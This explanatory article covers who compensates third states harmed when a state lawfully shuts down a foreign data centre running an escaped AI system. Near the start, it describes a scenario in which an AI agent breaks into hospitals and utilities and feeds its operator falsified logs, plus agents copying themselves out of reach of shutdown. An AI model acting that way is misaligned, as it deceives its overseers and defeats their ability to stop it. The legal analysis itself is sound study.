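# Compensation for third parties harmed when a state lawfully shuts down AI hosting abroad

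## What an AI hosting takedown is, whom it harms and the legal terms needed

An AI hosting takedown is an act that disables the data centre or cloud service on which an artificial intelligence (AI) system runs. A state might resort to one when a dangerous system has escaped its developer's control and nobody closer to the machines is able or willing to stop it. If the data centre is in another country, the first question is whether international law allows the state to act at all. Lawyers have written very little about a second question, which is who should bear the losses when a legally justified takedown harms people in other countries who used the same data centre but had nothing to do with the dangerous system. For example, a hospital might lose its patient records for a week, or a ministry might lose its files permanently.

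A takedown can involve four kinds of state. The acting state carries out the takedown. The host state has the data centre on its territory. The origin state is where a developer built the AI system or from which the system escaped. A user state is a third state that loses service, or whose hospitals, banks or companies do. One country can fill two of these roles, since a system may well run in the country where it was built. A user state is in the hardest position when it has no other role, because it did not create the danger, host it or decide how to end it.

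### Why strangers share a data centre with an AI system

A cloud provider fills buildings with computers and rents out their capacity. Customers rarely know which machine does their work, and thousands of them may depend on the same power supply and network links. An AI system can be one of these customers. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it.

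In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies house their computing. The agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and sends the firm falsified logs so that its monitoring doesn't reveal the break-ins. The model's original developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware.

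Colgan and colleagues describe six possible responses, in order of escalation: monitoring, voluntary disconnection, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the facility by its operator, forced disconnection from the network and cutting the electricity. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. Any of the first five can fail, for example because the agent holds passwords that no human knows about or because copies are already running on machines the developer does not control. The paper covers only what US authorities could do at home. A state acting abroad is probably in a weaker position because it has no authority to give a foreign operator orders, and it may therefore resort to the less precise methods sooner. This inference matters for third parties because less precise methods cut off service to more of them.

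Technology also limits how precise a shutdown can be. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a really strong AI system runs across multiple computers and systems, so it cannot be switched off at a single point. A state might have to disable one or more whole sites. Even then, it might cut off the hospital's service without stopping the AI. Colgan and colleagues warn that a shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue the order.

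### Two outages of 2026

Two sets of data centre outages in 2026 give some idea of how far such losses spread and how long they last. Both came from armed attacks in wars. Neither was an AI takedown or a precedent on whether one would be lawful.

Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Two sites stopped working and the third lost several modules. In Russia, the outages affected an airport website, a payment service whose users reported frozen funds, and glucose monitoring for people with diabetes. Outside Russia, people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

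Failed government email is a stronger basis for a claim between states than a failed taxi app, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by the Digital Economic Security Lab, a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, draws on public internet records that show which company handles a domain's email. By its estimate for 2025, Yandex appeared to handle email for about 11% of Tajikistan's public-sector domains and 7% of Kazakhstan's. Among private-sector domains, the share was about 6.5% in Belarus and 5% in Uzbekistan. Yandex sells email together with an office suite, so an organisation that loses its email may also lose its documents and calendars. These estimates measure dependence before the strikes, not how many offices lost their email in October, and Yandex's share abroad had been falling since 2022.

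The Yandex sites also housed AI hardware and ordinary services together. Three of the company's AI supercomputers were in the data centres that the drones hit, two of them at Sasovo, the first target, according to The Times Of Central Asia's *Yandex Drone Attack*. Yandex supplies cloud hosting and other services to more than 50,000 businesses. A state that wanted to stop only the supercomputers would have had to avoid disrupting everything around them.

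The damage in the Gulf was more lasting. Iranian drones struck data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in early March. Six months later, AWS told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones. A zone is a separately run part of a provider's regional network. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, also quotes the company as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The customers who permanently lost data were therefore those who had kept it in one place.

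Some of the Gulf damage came from the strikes and some from the water used to put out the fires. A takedown that cuts power or network links might leave the disks intact, and its victims would lose days of service rather than their records. Much of the harm to third parties thus depends on which method the acting state chooses.

### Escaped agents, and no takedown so far

In 2026, AI agents entered outside systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). More cases had come to light by the end of September, including one involving an Australian government website. Tsvetelina van Benthem surveys them in *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!,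 the blog of the European Journal of International Law. She notes that the incidents have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, and that future ones might involve relations between states.

No state appears to have answered such an incident with an AI hosting takedown as of early December 2026. In the nearest recent parallel, a case of ordinary crime, officials seized the web domain of Virtualine in October 2026. Virtualine is a Russian-speaking "bulletproof" hosting provider, meaning one that shelters criminal customers from complaints and police. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, describes it as among the most active of its kind that year. The parallel is weak because seizing a domain takes away an address, which is much narrower than switching off a data centre, and because the customers of a criminal host make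 poor claimants. There is therefore no case law on AI takedowns to report, and any account of what the acting state owes has to be inferred from general rules.

### A worked example

The rules are easier to test on a single invented case, in which an AI system escapes from a developer in the origin state and runs in a data centre in the host state. The acting state disables that data centre for nine days, although the danger ends after day four.

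In the user state, a public hospital loses €1 million a day, and one patient dies. A private bank incurs costs of €2 million a day and loses another €3 million a day in profit. The tax ministry loses data worth €12 million.

| Loss in the user state | Days 1–4 | Days 5–9 | Whole outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hospital, €1 million a day | €4 million | €5 million | €9 million |
| Private bank, costs of €2 million a day | €8 million | €10 million | €18 million |
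| Private bank, lost profit of €3 million a day | €12 million | €15 million | €27 million |
| Tax ministry, lost data (a single loss) | – | – | €12 million |
| Total | €24 million | €30 million | €66 million |

The daily losses in the table come to €54 million, or €66 million with the ministry's data. The patient's death has no figure because putting a price on it is a legal problem.

The victims include both public bodies and a private bank because the law treats them differently. The user state can present the hospital's and the ministry's losses as its own, but it would have to take up the bank's case through diplomatic protection, a state's claim against another state for injury done to its national. The bank's costs are listed separately from its lost profit because a tribunal might accept one and refuse the other. The gap between day four and day nine matters because a defence based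 on danger may no longer apply once the danger has passed, and more than half of the daily losses, €30 million, arise after that point.

### From the act to the payment

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state is responsible for breaking an international obligation and what legal consequences follow. The standard text is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or ILC Articles, by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that works on codifying international law. Courts and commentators regard the articles, which are not a treaty, as a largely accurate statement of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as law.

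The ILC Articles contain secondary rules, which set out what follows when a state breaches an obligation. The obligations themselves come from primary rules, which tell states what they must or must not do. The International Law Commission (2001) stressed in its commentary that the articles do not attempt to define the content of those obligations. The articles therefore give the hospital no right to uninterrupted cloud service, and any such right would have to come from another source.

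A claim then goes through four steps:

1. **Attribution.** The conduct must belong to the state. Under Article 4 the acts of any state organ do, which covers a takedown by an army or an intelligence agency. Under Article 8 private conduct counts as well if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. A cloud company that switches off its own site after an informal request from a government is a harder case.
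2. **Breach.** The conduct must fall short of what an international obligation requires of that state (Article 12). Under Article 42, a state that claims as an injured state must also show that the obligation ran to it, either individually or as a specially affected member of a group. The acting state may have violated the host state's sovereignty without breaking any promise or duty to the user state.
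3. **Defence.** The acting state may have a recognised excuse. The ILC Articles call these excuses circumstances precluding wrongfulness.
4. **Consequence.** If there is a breach and no defence, the state owes full reparation for the injury, material or moral (Article 31). Reparation means restitution, compensation and satisfaction, the last of which may be an acknowledgement or an apology. Compensation extends to lost profit so far as the claimant can establish it (Article 36).

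The most likely defences in a takedown are necessity, countermeasures and self-defence. Necessity is the defence that breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. A countermeasure is a non-forcible breach of an obligation owed to a state that has acted wrongfully, meant to bring that state back into compliance. Self-defence is a state's right under the United Nations Charter to respond to an armed attack, with force if need be.

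A frightened host state might well invite the acting state to carry out the takedown. Under Article 20, valid consent removes the wrongfulness of an act only in relation to the state that gave it, so the host state can waive its own complaint about the takedown but not the user state's.

### What "justified" means

"Justified" has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech, where it implies that nobody owes anything. When the International Law Commission returned to the subject in 2006, in its work on international organisations, it explained that the defences justify or excuse not performing an obligation but do not annul or terminate it. Under Article 27(a), the state must comply with the obligation again once the excuse no longer applies. In the example, an acting state that relied on the danger would need another explanation for days five to nine.

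A successful defence rules out reparation, which a state owes only for a wrong, but the state may still owe compensation on another basis. The International Law Commission accepts in its commentary that states may have to compensate for the consequences of conduct that international law does not prohibit, or even expressly permits, and gives the example of property duly taken for a public purpose. The duty to pay is then a primary obligation, and the state does wrong only if it fails to pay for the property. Anyone who relies on such a duty has to identify the rule that creates it.

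A "justified" takedown can therefore mean two different things for the user state. The acting state may have broken no obligation towards it, in which case the user state needs a primary rule that requires payment for lawful harm. Or the acting state may have broken an obligation but have a defence, in which case Article 27(b) leaves open the question of compensation for "any material loss". The hospital, the bank and the ministry lose the same amount in both cases, but the second seems better for the user state because even an excused breach gives it an argument for compensation under the ILC Articles.

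## Finding a legal right of the third state that was breached

To establish a breach, a user state has to identify a right of its own that the acting state violated. Even a large loss is not enough, because breach and loss can occur separately. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty that obliges its parties to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it breaches the treaty even if nobody loses anything. Loss can also occur without a breach. If a central bank raises interest rates and borrowers in other countries go bankrupt as a result, their governments have no claim.

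The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, applied this distinction in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power* (1970). Belgium had claimed compensation from Spain for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt. The court rejected the claim because the alleged wrong concerned the company's rights. The shareholders' interests had suffered, but a state is responsible only if it injures a legal right.

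A user state is in a position much like Belgium's. The takedown hits a data centre in another country, and the harm reaches the hospital through a contract for cloud service. The hospital has an obvious interest in keeping its patient records online, but that interest does not determine what the acting state owed the user state. The distinction between interests and rights also matters if the acting state pleads a countermeasure, since indirect effects on a third state's interests are not in themselves a breach. The user state therefore has to search existing law for a right that fits, and states devised most of the candidates for other situations.

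### Whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break

Sovereignty is the most obvious candidate. The best-known text on how it applies to computer networks is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding study by international law experts. Its Rule 4 says that a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Van Benthem explains in her EJIL: Talk! post that an operation can do this either by infringing the other state's territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions, meaning tasks that belong to the state alone, such as collecting taxes.

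Some lawyers doubt that Rule 4 is law. Lawfare's *Defend Forward and Sovereignty* accepts that a cyber operation can break particular rules that derive from sovereignty, such as the prohibition on the use of force, but questions whether sovereignty prohibits anything beyond those rules. It describes the Tallinn commentary on this point as "quite ambitious". *In Defense of Sovereignty in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0*, by a member of the expert group, answers the same objection, that sovereignty is a background principle that binds states only through other rules. If the critics are right, the user state loses its best argument, because the other rules are hard to apply to a remote outage.

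Van Benthem assumes that the obligation exists and leaves the dispute aside. A claimant can't do that, because the acting state may be one that denies it. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts current national positions into three camps:

- France and the African Union, whose common position represents 55 states, regard any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure on a state's territory as a violation, whatever its effects.
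- Most Western and like-minded states accept sovereignty as a rule but require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. Japan is an example.
- The United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule has yet formed in international law, a view it put forward in 2018, 2021 and 2022. The United States has avoided a clear answer, allowing only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

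Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position. But he concedes that custom requires consistent practice, accepted as law, among the states whose interests are specially affected, rather than a majority vote. Those states surely include the ones with the most capable cyber forces.

If a customary rule exists, the United Kingdom's denial would not by itself exempt it, because a state is exempt only if it objected persistently while the rule was forming. But a user state with a claim against the United Kingdom would have to prove the rule before it could argue about the facts. It would not have to do so in a claim against France, which would already have conceded the rule.

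The strictest view of sovereignty helps a user state least. The African Union's wording covers access to infrastructure "located on the territory of a foreign State", which in a takedown is the host state. Under this wording, the acting state violates the host state's sovereignty as soon as it gains access, but the user state has no violation to claim because nobody has entered its territory.

The effects-based position is more useful to the user state, since effects can cross borders. Kurosaki criticises that position because it does not cover the theft of an AI model or the corruption of its training data, after which the victim's system goes on working normally. A takedown, by contrast, is meant to stop systems from working, so loss of functionality is easy to show, at least in the data centre itself. It is harder to say whether the user state can rely on that loss, and the published positions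 on AI infrastructure were not written with distant customers in mind.

### Effects on the user state's territory

In the worked example, the hospital's own computers are undamaged but cannot reach the patient records. The question is whether infrastructure in the user state has lost its functionality. In its published position, Costa Rica recognises two forms of lost functionality. In the first, physical components need to be repaired or replaced, or the operation compromises equipment that depends on them. In the second, the operating system or database that the infrastructure relies on stops functioning as intended, as in a ransomware attack.

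The second form nearly fits the hospital's situation, because the hospital's computers rely on a database that has stopped responding. But Costa Rica's wording concerns the cyber infrastructure that the operation targeted. The acting state targeted a building in the host state, so the hospital would have to argue that its own machines were part of the target because they could not work without that building.

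The Czech position, collected by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, is broader on harm. It treats a cyber operation as a violation if it causes death, injury or significant physical damage, or if it disrupts infrastructure with a significant impact on national security, the economy, public health or the environment. A hospital losing access to its records for nine days, and a patient dying as a result, might meet either test. But the Czech list concerns operations "in a State's territory", and on the plain reading a takedown in the host state is not an operation in the user state. The user state could reply that an operation takes place wherever it has its effects, but no ruling on an AI takedown supports that reply.

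Physical spillover is a better-developed subject. In the spring of 2026, Russian electronic warfare apparently diverted Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states, and one exploded at an oil storage site in Latvia. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* concludes that Russia violated Baltic sovereignty even if it diverted the drones accidentally while defending itself. On this analysis, it is enough that the Russian measures were a significant part of the causal chain and materially contributed to the incursions.

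A user state could make good use of this reasoning, since it too is a bystander harmed by a state that was dealing with a danger from elsewhere. But the drones crossed a border and damaged oil tanks, while in an outage nothing enters the user state. A service from abroad stops, and without a treaty states do not generally owe one another a continuous supply of anything. This is probably the greatest weakness of the territorial argument. The best answer to it is the patient's death, which is physical harm on the user state's own soil. The chain of causes is longer than in the drone case, however, and the user state would have to show that the missing records caused the death, rather than the illness or a mistake by the hospital.

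### Interference with the work of government

The other basis in Rule 4 requires no physical harm. The Tallinn commentary lists tax collection, elections and the delivery of social services among the protected functions. The Czech position likewise covers interference with data or services essential to inherently governmental functions, if the operation significantly disrupts those functions. A tax ministry that has permanently lost its files fits this description much better than a hospital or a bank does. The location of the servers also seems less important here, because the rule protects an activity that the user state carries out on its own territory.

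Two difficulties remain. The Czech position applies the same territorial limit to government functions as to physical harm. The disruption must also be significant, and the cost of the lost data isn't enough to show that. If a ministry lost data worth €12 million but kept collecting taxes using older copies, the loss would be expensive but the disruption minor. Its case would be much stronger if it could not send out tax assessments for a year.

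Usurpation, unlike interference, means carrying out a function that belongs to another state, for example by conducting a police search there without permission. Costa Rica regards this as a breach whatever the effect on hardware or software. A takedown does not usurp any function of the user state, since the acting state has not tried to take over work such as tax collection or policing there.

Van Benthem notes in her EJIL: Talk! analysis that the United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and plans to designate them as essential services too. In domestic law, such labels impose duties on operators, such as reducing risks and reporting incidents. She suggests that they may also affect how obligations deriving from sovereignty apply between states, which might strengthen the governmental argument.

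A user state that has publicly designated a service as essential would find it easier to prove that losing the service was serious, and harder for others to claim that they could not have known. The effect is limited because a designation usually covers infrastructure at home, while the disabled data centre is abroad. More importantly, one state cannot create an obligation for another by labelling something as critical. The user state can use the designation as evidence, but it still needs a legal rule that applies to the facts.

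### Harm that nobody intended

The acting state wants to stop the AI system. It almost certainly does not intend to harm the hospital, and it may not know that the hospital uses the data centre. Van Benthem asks whether the obligations that protect sovereignty require intent or another mental element. She considers a related case in which a state uses an AI model for defence and the model, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty.

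Under the law of state responsibility, intent generally matters only if the particular obligation requires it. Otherwise, according to the International Law Commission's commentary, only the act counts. The drone analysis applies this rule to sovereignty and finds no requirement of intent. It also regards foreseeability as irrelevant, even where a drone's onboard AI may have chosen the wrong target. If that is correct, not knowing that there was a hospital is no defence to a claim for breach of sovereignty.

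Just Security takes a different view of the prohibition on the use of force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force "against" another state, and Just Security reads that word as implying a purpose. Unintended effects on a third state would then normally fall outside the prohibition, unless the acting state knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen and took no precautions. A user state would gain little from this exception, because force also implies destructive physical consequences, and most of the losses in an outage are not physical.

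### Non-intervention and coercion

A user state that cannot rely on sovereignty might turn to the rule against intervention, which all sides accept. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes intervention as coercive behaviour by one state in relation to another's inherently sovereign powers. The user state would struggle to show coercion. The acting state wants an AI system to stop and does not want the user state to change any policy, so the outage does not pressure the user state to do anything.

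The United Kingdom does not accept a rule of sovereignty, so it reads non-intervention broadly to fill the gap. In a 2022 speech, its attorney general gave the example of cyber operations that coercively prevent the provision of essential medical services. A hospital's lawyers would certainly quote that speech in a claim against the United Kingdom, but the example covers only coercive operations. Even under the broad British approach, as Kurosaki describes it, the rule is hard to apply to an operation that deprives a state of an asset without compelling a change in government decisions.

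The answer would be different if the acting state used the outage as leverage. Suppose that on day five, after the danger had passed, it refused to let the data centre restart until user states signed an agreement on AI hosting. It would then be using the loss of service to pressure those states on decisions they are entitled to make freely, and the claim for days five to nine would be much stronger than the claim for the first four.

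### Duties in telecommunications law

Nearly every state is a party to the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The Constitution seems a promising source of a legal right for the third state, because its parties undertake to provide the channels and installations needed for rapid and uninterrupted international telecommunications, and to safeguard those within their jurisdiction.

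These last words largely defeat the claim. The duty to safeguard an installation rests on the host state, because the installation stands within its jurisdiction. Another state probably does not breach this duty by attacking the installation from outside. The treaty also may not cover data centres, since telecommunication means sending and receiving signals, whereas a data centre mainly stores and processes information. An acting state that cuts the centre's network links is more likely to fall under the treaty than one that cuts its electricity, although the effect on the hospital would be the same.

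The treaty also lets a state suspend international telecommunications, either generally or only with certain countries, as long as it immediately notifies the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General. The parties accept no responsibility towards users for damages. This exclusion seems to rule out a claim by the hospital or the bank under the treaty, but it doesn't expressly cover what one state owes another.

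If the acting state suspended service on its own network and told nobody, the breach a user state could most easily prove is the failure to notify. That breach would justify little compensation, because it caused only the loss that the hospital could have avoided with prompt notice, perhaps by switching to a backup some hours earlier.

A broader duty to warn might come from the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states. The acting state knows of the danger even better than Albania did, because it plans the takedown. However, Albania's duty followed from its control over its own territory, where the mines lay, so extending that duty to a state that acts abroad is an argument by analogy. The precedent fits a host state that knew of the takedown in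 advance and did not warn other states.

### Immunity, trade, investment and human rights

State immunity in its usual form protects a state and its property from the courts of other states, so it may not protect the ministry's files from a shutdown. If the acting state used a court order to seize the servers, the user state could object that the servers held its data, and a judge would have to decide whether files on rented machines count as state property. If a military unit disabled the power supply instead, there would be no court proceedings, so this immunity would not apply.

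Embassy files have stronger protection. Diplomatic archives are inviolable wherever they are, and even a state taking countermeasures must respect them under Article 50 of the ILC Articles. A foreign ministry that kept embassy files in the data centre might therefore have a better claim than the tax ministry in the example, particularly if the takedown destroyed the files. Its claim would be more doubtful if the takedown only briefly interrupted access and left every file intact and unread.

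Economic treaties rarely give the user state a claim against the acting state. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services mainly governs how a member treats foreign services and suppliers in its own market, and it contains an exception for essential security interests. When the bank buys cloud service from a company in the host state, the trade is between the user state and the host state. Investment treaties protect investments that investors from one party make in the other's territory, and the bank has probably invested nothing in the acting state. A user-state company would have a stronger claim if it owned servers in the acting state and lost them because that state also shut down sites at home.

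Human rights treaties can protect the patient directly, and the ILC Articles do not exclude rights that belong to individuals. But a state generally owes duties under these treaties only to people within its jurisdiction, meaning those under its authority or control. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that people hit by a NATO air strike on a Belgrade broadcaster were not within the attacking states' jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, a power cut is unlikely to bring a patient in another country within the jurisdiction of the state that caused it.

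In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee took the wider view that the right to life covers people abroad whose lives a state's activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. That gives the patient's family an argument if the acting state knew that a hospital depended on the site. The argument would not help the bank, and the available proceedings differ from those between states.

### The hospital, the bank and the ministry

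Under these tests, each victim in the worked example has a different starting point. The rankings are an inference from the published positions, as no tribunal has ruled on such a case.

| Victim | Most promising right | Main weakness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax ministry | Freedom from interference with inherently governmental functions | The data stood abroad, and the disruption must be significant | €12 million |
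| Public hospital | Freedom from serious harmful effects on territory | The takedown happened elsewhere, and the chain of causes is long | €9 million and one death |
| Private bank | Freedom from serious harmful effects on territory | One bank's commercial loss is rarely a serious harm to the state | €45 million |

The ministry usually has the strongest case because its loss directly impairs the state's own functions. The hospital could try the same argument, since the Tallinn commentary includes social services among its examples. But many countries leave much of their health care to private providers, so it is hard to describe treating patients as something only a state can do. Running a public health service may be a better description, and a published designation of the kind van Benthem discusses could help.

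The bank suffered about two thirds of the losses in the example but has the weakest claim at this step. Under the Czech position, disruption can count if it has a significant impact on the economy, but a €45 million loss at one private company is unlikely to have that effect in most countries. The bank's claim would be stronger if it operated the national payment system or paid out state pensions, because the outage would then affect the public as well as its shareholders.

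### Why the host state has an easier case

The host state can identify a breached right more easily than a third state can. If the acting state sends in agents or bombs the building, it violates the host state's territorial sovereignty on any view, because the dispute over Rule 4 concerns cyber operations. If it acts remotely, France and the African Union would treat the access itself as a violation, and most Western states would treat the loss of functionality as one. The host state could also claim usurpation, because shutting down a dangerous system is close to police work. These claims could still fail if the host state consented or the acting state has a defence.

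This right does not depend on who owns or runs the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% weighted by investment, but all of the sites are on another state's territory.

The acting state could, however, avoid this problem by working through the foreign operators. A state may claim authority over its own companies even when they act abroad, so the United States could order an American operator to switch off a site in the host state. Because no foreign official would enter the building or break into its network, the host state would have a less clear complaint and would have to argue that the order itself interfered with its authority. The user state's position would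 be even weaker, because from its side the shutdown would look like a supplier withdrawing a service, which is normally a matter of contract.

### Signs of a claim that will fail

Some claims are likely to fail at this step, before anyone has discussed defences or money. A user state should be worried if its draft claim has any of these features:

- It contains detailed accounts of the losses but relies on a general duty not to cause harm, without a treaty provision or customary rule that binds this acting state.
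- Every breach it alleges, such as the entry into the building or the damage to the servers, was a breach of the host state's rights.
- The only promise of uninterrupted service is in a contract with the cloud provider.
- The user state has itself denied that sovereignty is a rule in cyberspace, perhaps to protect its own operations abroad. The acting state will quote that position back to it.
- The affected office kept working from backups, so that the evidence shows extra costs but no serious disruption of a government function.

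## When the takedown is defended as a countermeasure or as self-defence

If the user state can identify a right that the takedown breached, for instance because its tax ministry could no longer do its work, the acting state will plead a defence. Which defence it chooses largely determines what it owes. Pleading a countermeasure gives it no protection against a claim by an innocent state. Self-defence may give it some, although the law is unsettled, and an order from the UN Security Council probably gives it the most.

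### An excuse that works against one state

Under Article 22 of the ILC Articles, a countermeasure removes the wrongfulness of an act only in relation to the state that did wrong first. Article 49 allows the injured state to take the measure only to induce the wrongdoer to stop its conduct and make reparation.

A takedown can be justified as a countermeasure only if the host state has first broken international law. A host state does not do so merely because a private company on its territory rents computers to a dangerous AI system. The acting state would have to show that the host state controlled the system, or that it knew of the danger and failed to take steps that international law required.

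Article 50 rules out force, so a missile strike cannot be a countermeasure, but a remote shutdown can. CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, a collection of national positions, includes a 2019 Dutch statement that gives nearly this example, a cyber operation to shut down networks or systems that another state is using for a cyberattack. It is harder to show that the takedown was meant to make the host state change its behaviour, as a countermeasure must be. A takedown stops the AI system whether or not the host state changes anything, so the acting state has to explain how it put pressure on the host state. A countermeasure should also be reversible as far as possible. Engineers can reconnect a network link but cannot restore the tax ministry's files if the takedown wiped the only copy.

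An acting state that the host state has not injured may also be unable to justify the takedown as a countermeasure, because states disagree about whether one state may take countermeasures on behalf of another. France rejects such countermeasures, and Canada sees too little state practice to permit them, while Estonia and Costa Rica accept them in some form. Chatham House (2024) accepts that third states may help an injured state take its own countermeasures, provided their help does not otherwise breach international law.

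### Two sentences about third parties

In its commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*, the International Law Commission explains that an act directed against a third state does not fit the definition of a countermeasure and cannot be justified as one. The Commission accepts that a countermeasure may indirectly affect third parties and still fall within Article 22, as long as those effects involve no independent breach of an obligation to them.

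An AI hosting takedown used as a countermeasure is aimed at the host state, but it may still breach a duty to the user state. According to the commentary on Article 49 in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), a countermeasure that breaches an obligation owed to a third state remains wrongful towards that state, regardless of which state it was aimed at.

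A user state with a breached right can therefore claim full reparation under Article 31, as if the acting state had no defence, but a user state without one gets nothing. The commission gives the example of a state that suspends a trade agreement with a wrongdoer, causing companies to lose business or even go bankrupt. It says third parties with no individual rights in the matter "cannot complain".

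In the worked example, this test could lead to different results for victims of the same outage. If the loss of the tax files was an unlawful interference with government functions, the acting state owes the full €12 million, even if its countermeasure was entirely lawful towards the host state. The bank's €45 million loss looks much like the losses of the bankrupt companies, so the bank probably gets nothing. The hospital's €9 million claim and the claim for the patient's death depend on whether the user state can prove a serious and unlawful effect on its territory. None of these answers depends on how grave the danger was. The acting state would have to pay the ministry even if the takedown prevented a catastrophe, and it would probably owe the bank nothing even if the takedown was an overreaction to a minor danger.

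### The sinking of the *Cysne*

The leading case on bystanders, decided almost a century ago, concerns the *Cysne*, a Portuguese ship that a German submarine sank in May 1915. The ship was carrying pit props, timber used to support mine roofs, to Britain, and Portugal was still neutral. Germany had added pit props to its list of contraband, goods that a state at war may stop from reaching its enemy. It defended the addition as a reprisal for British violations of the law of naval war.

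The arbitral tribunal rejected this defence in 1930. It held that a state may take reprisals only against the state that provoked them. Portugal had not provoked any, so Germany was responsible to Portugal. The tribunal conceded that legitimate reprisals may affect the nationals of an innocent state, but described this as an indirect and unintentional consequence that the state taking the reprisals will in practice always try to avoid or limit.

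The case concerned armed reprisals, which differ from modern countermeasures, but the International Law Commission applies the same principle to both. The Commission relies on *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, in which the International Court of Justice held that a countermeasure must be directed against the responsible state.

The *Cysne* is a weaker precedent for an outage than it first appears, because Germany sank a Portuguese ship, whereas the acting state disables a data centre owned by someone in the host state. The user state is more like a Portuguese merchant with goods on a British ship, whose loss the tribunal might well have called indirect.

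However, the word "unintentional" could help the user state. An acting state that had the data centre's customer list, saw a hospital on it and made no effort to spare the hospital would find it awkward to call the harm unintentional. This argument is limited because the tribunal was describing what states do in practice and did not clearly impose a duty to limit the harm. The commission's later test also no longer depends on intention, only on whether there was a breach.

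### What states have said about bystanders

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 adopts the same principle for cyberspace. Its Rule 25 prohibits a countermeasure that violates a legal obligation owed to a third state "or other party". Read literally, this rule goes slightly further than the ILC Articles, under which a measure can be lawful towards the host state but wrongful towards the user state. The host state might therefore argue that violating the user state's rights makes the whole measure unlawful. That argument affects what the host state can claim, but the user state would receive the same sum on either reading.

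Governments have been less explicit. Most of the national positions collected by CCDCOE protect third states only by limiting whom a countermeasure may target. Canada, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom all require it to be directed at the responsible state. Germany goes furthest towards recognising the problem. In 2021 it warned that close cross-border links between computer infrastructure make cyber countermeasures especially prone to "unwanted or even unlawful side effects", and that states must check the legal limits with particular care. By calling some side effects unlawful, Germany appears to accept that a measure aimed at one state can breach the rights of another, but it does not say what compensation would follow.

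The Swiss position is less favourable to a user state. Switzerland considers that a state may in some cases compromise computer systems abroad even if they were not the original source of the incident, as long as the aim is to make the responsible state comply. An acting state could cite this to defend shutting down a shared data centre. The argument would help against the host state, but the Swiss statement does not address systems in a country that has done nothing wrong.

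These rules also give third states no right to a warning, so a state can comply without telling the hospital's government anything. The injured state must normally notify the responsible state before it takes a countermeasure, but several governments, including those of Israel and the United Kingdom, deny that this duty is absolute in cyberspace.

The proportionality requirement gives third parties some indirect protection. Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury suffered, and the commission's commentary allows the position of other affected states to count in that assessment. If the acting state switched off a whole site when it could have isolated a few servers, the harm to user states is evidence that the measure was disproportionate. Disproportionality makes the measure wrongful towards the host state, but it does not create a right for the bank.

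### When a company has rights of its own

A countermeasure might also conflict with rights a treaty gives companies. Two arbitral tribunals disagreed about this in disputes over the same Mexican tax. In 2002 Mexico put a 20% tax on soft drinks containing sweeteners other than cane sugar. The tax hurt American companies that made corn syrup in Mexico, and they brought claims under the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Mexico answered that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States, which it accused of breaking NAFTA promises on access for Mexican sugar.

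| | *Archer Daniels Midland* (2007) | *Corn Products* (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the treaty's substantive rights? | The investor's state; the investor has a procedural right to bring a claim | The investor itself |
| Can a countermeasure against that state defeat the investor's claim? | Yes, if it meets all the conditions | No |
| Why did Mexico's defence fail? | The tax was not meant to induce American compliance, and it was disproportionate | The investor's rights were separate, and Mexico had not established a prior American breach |

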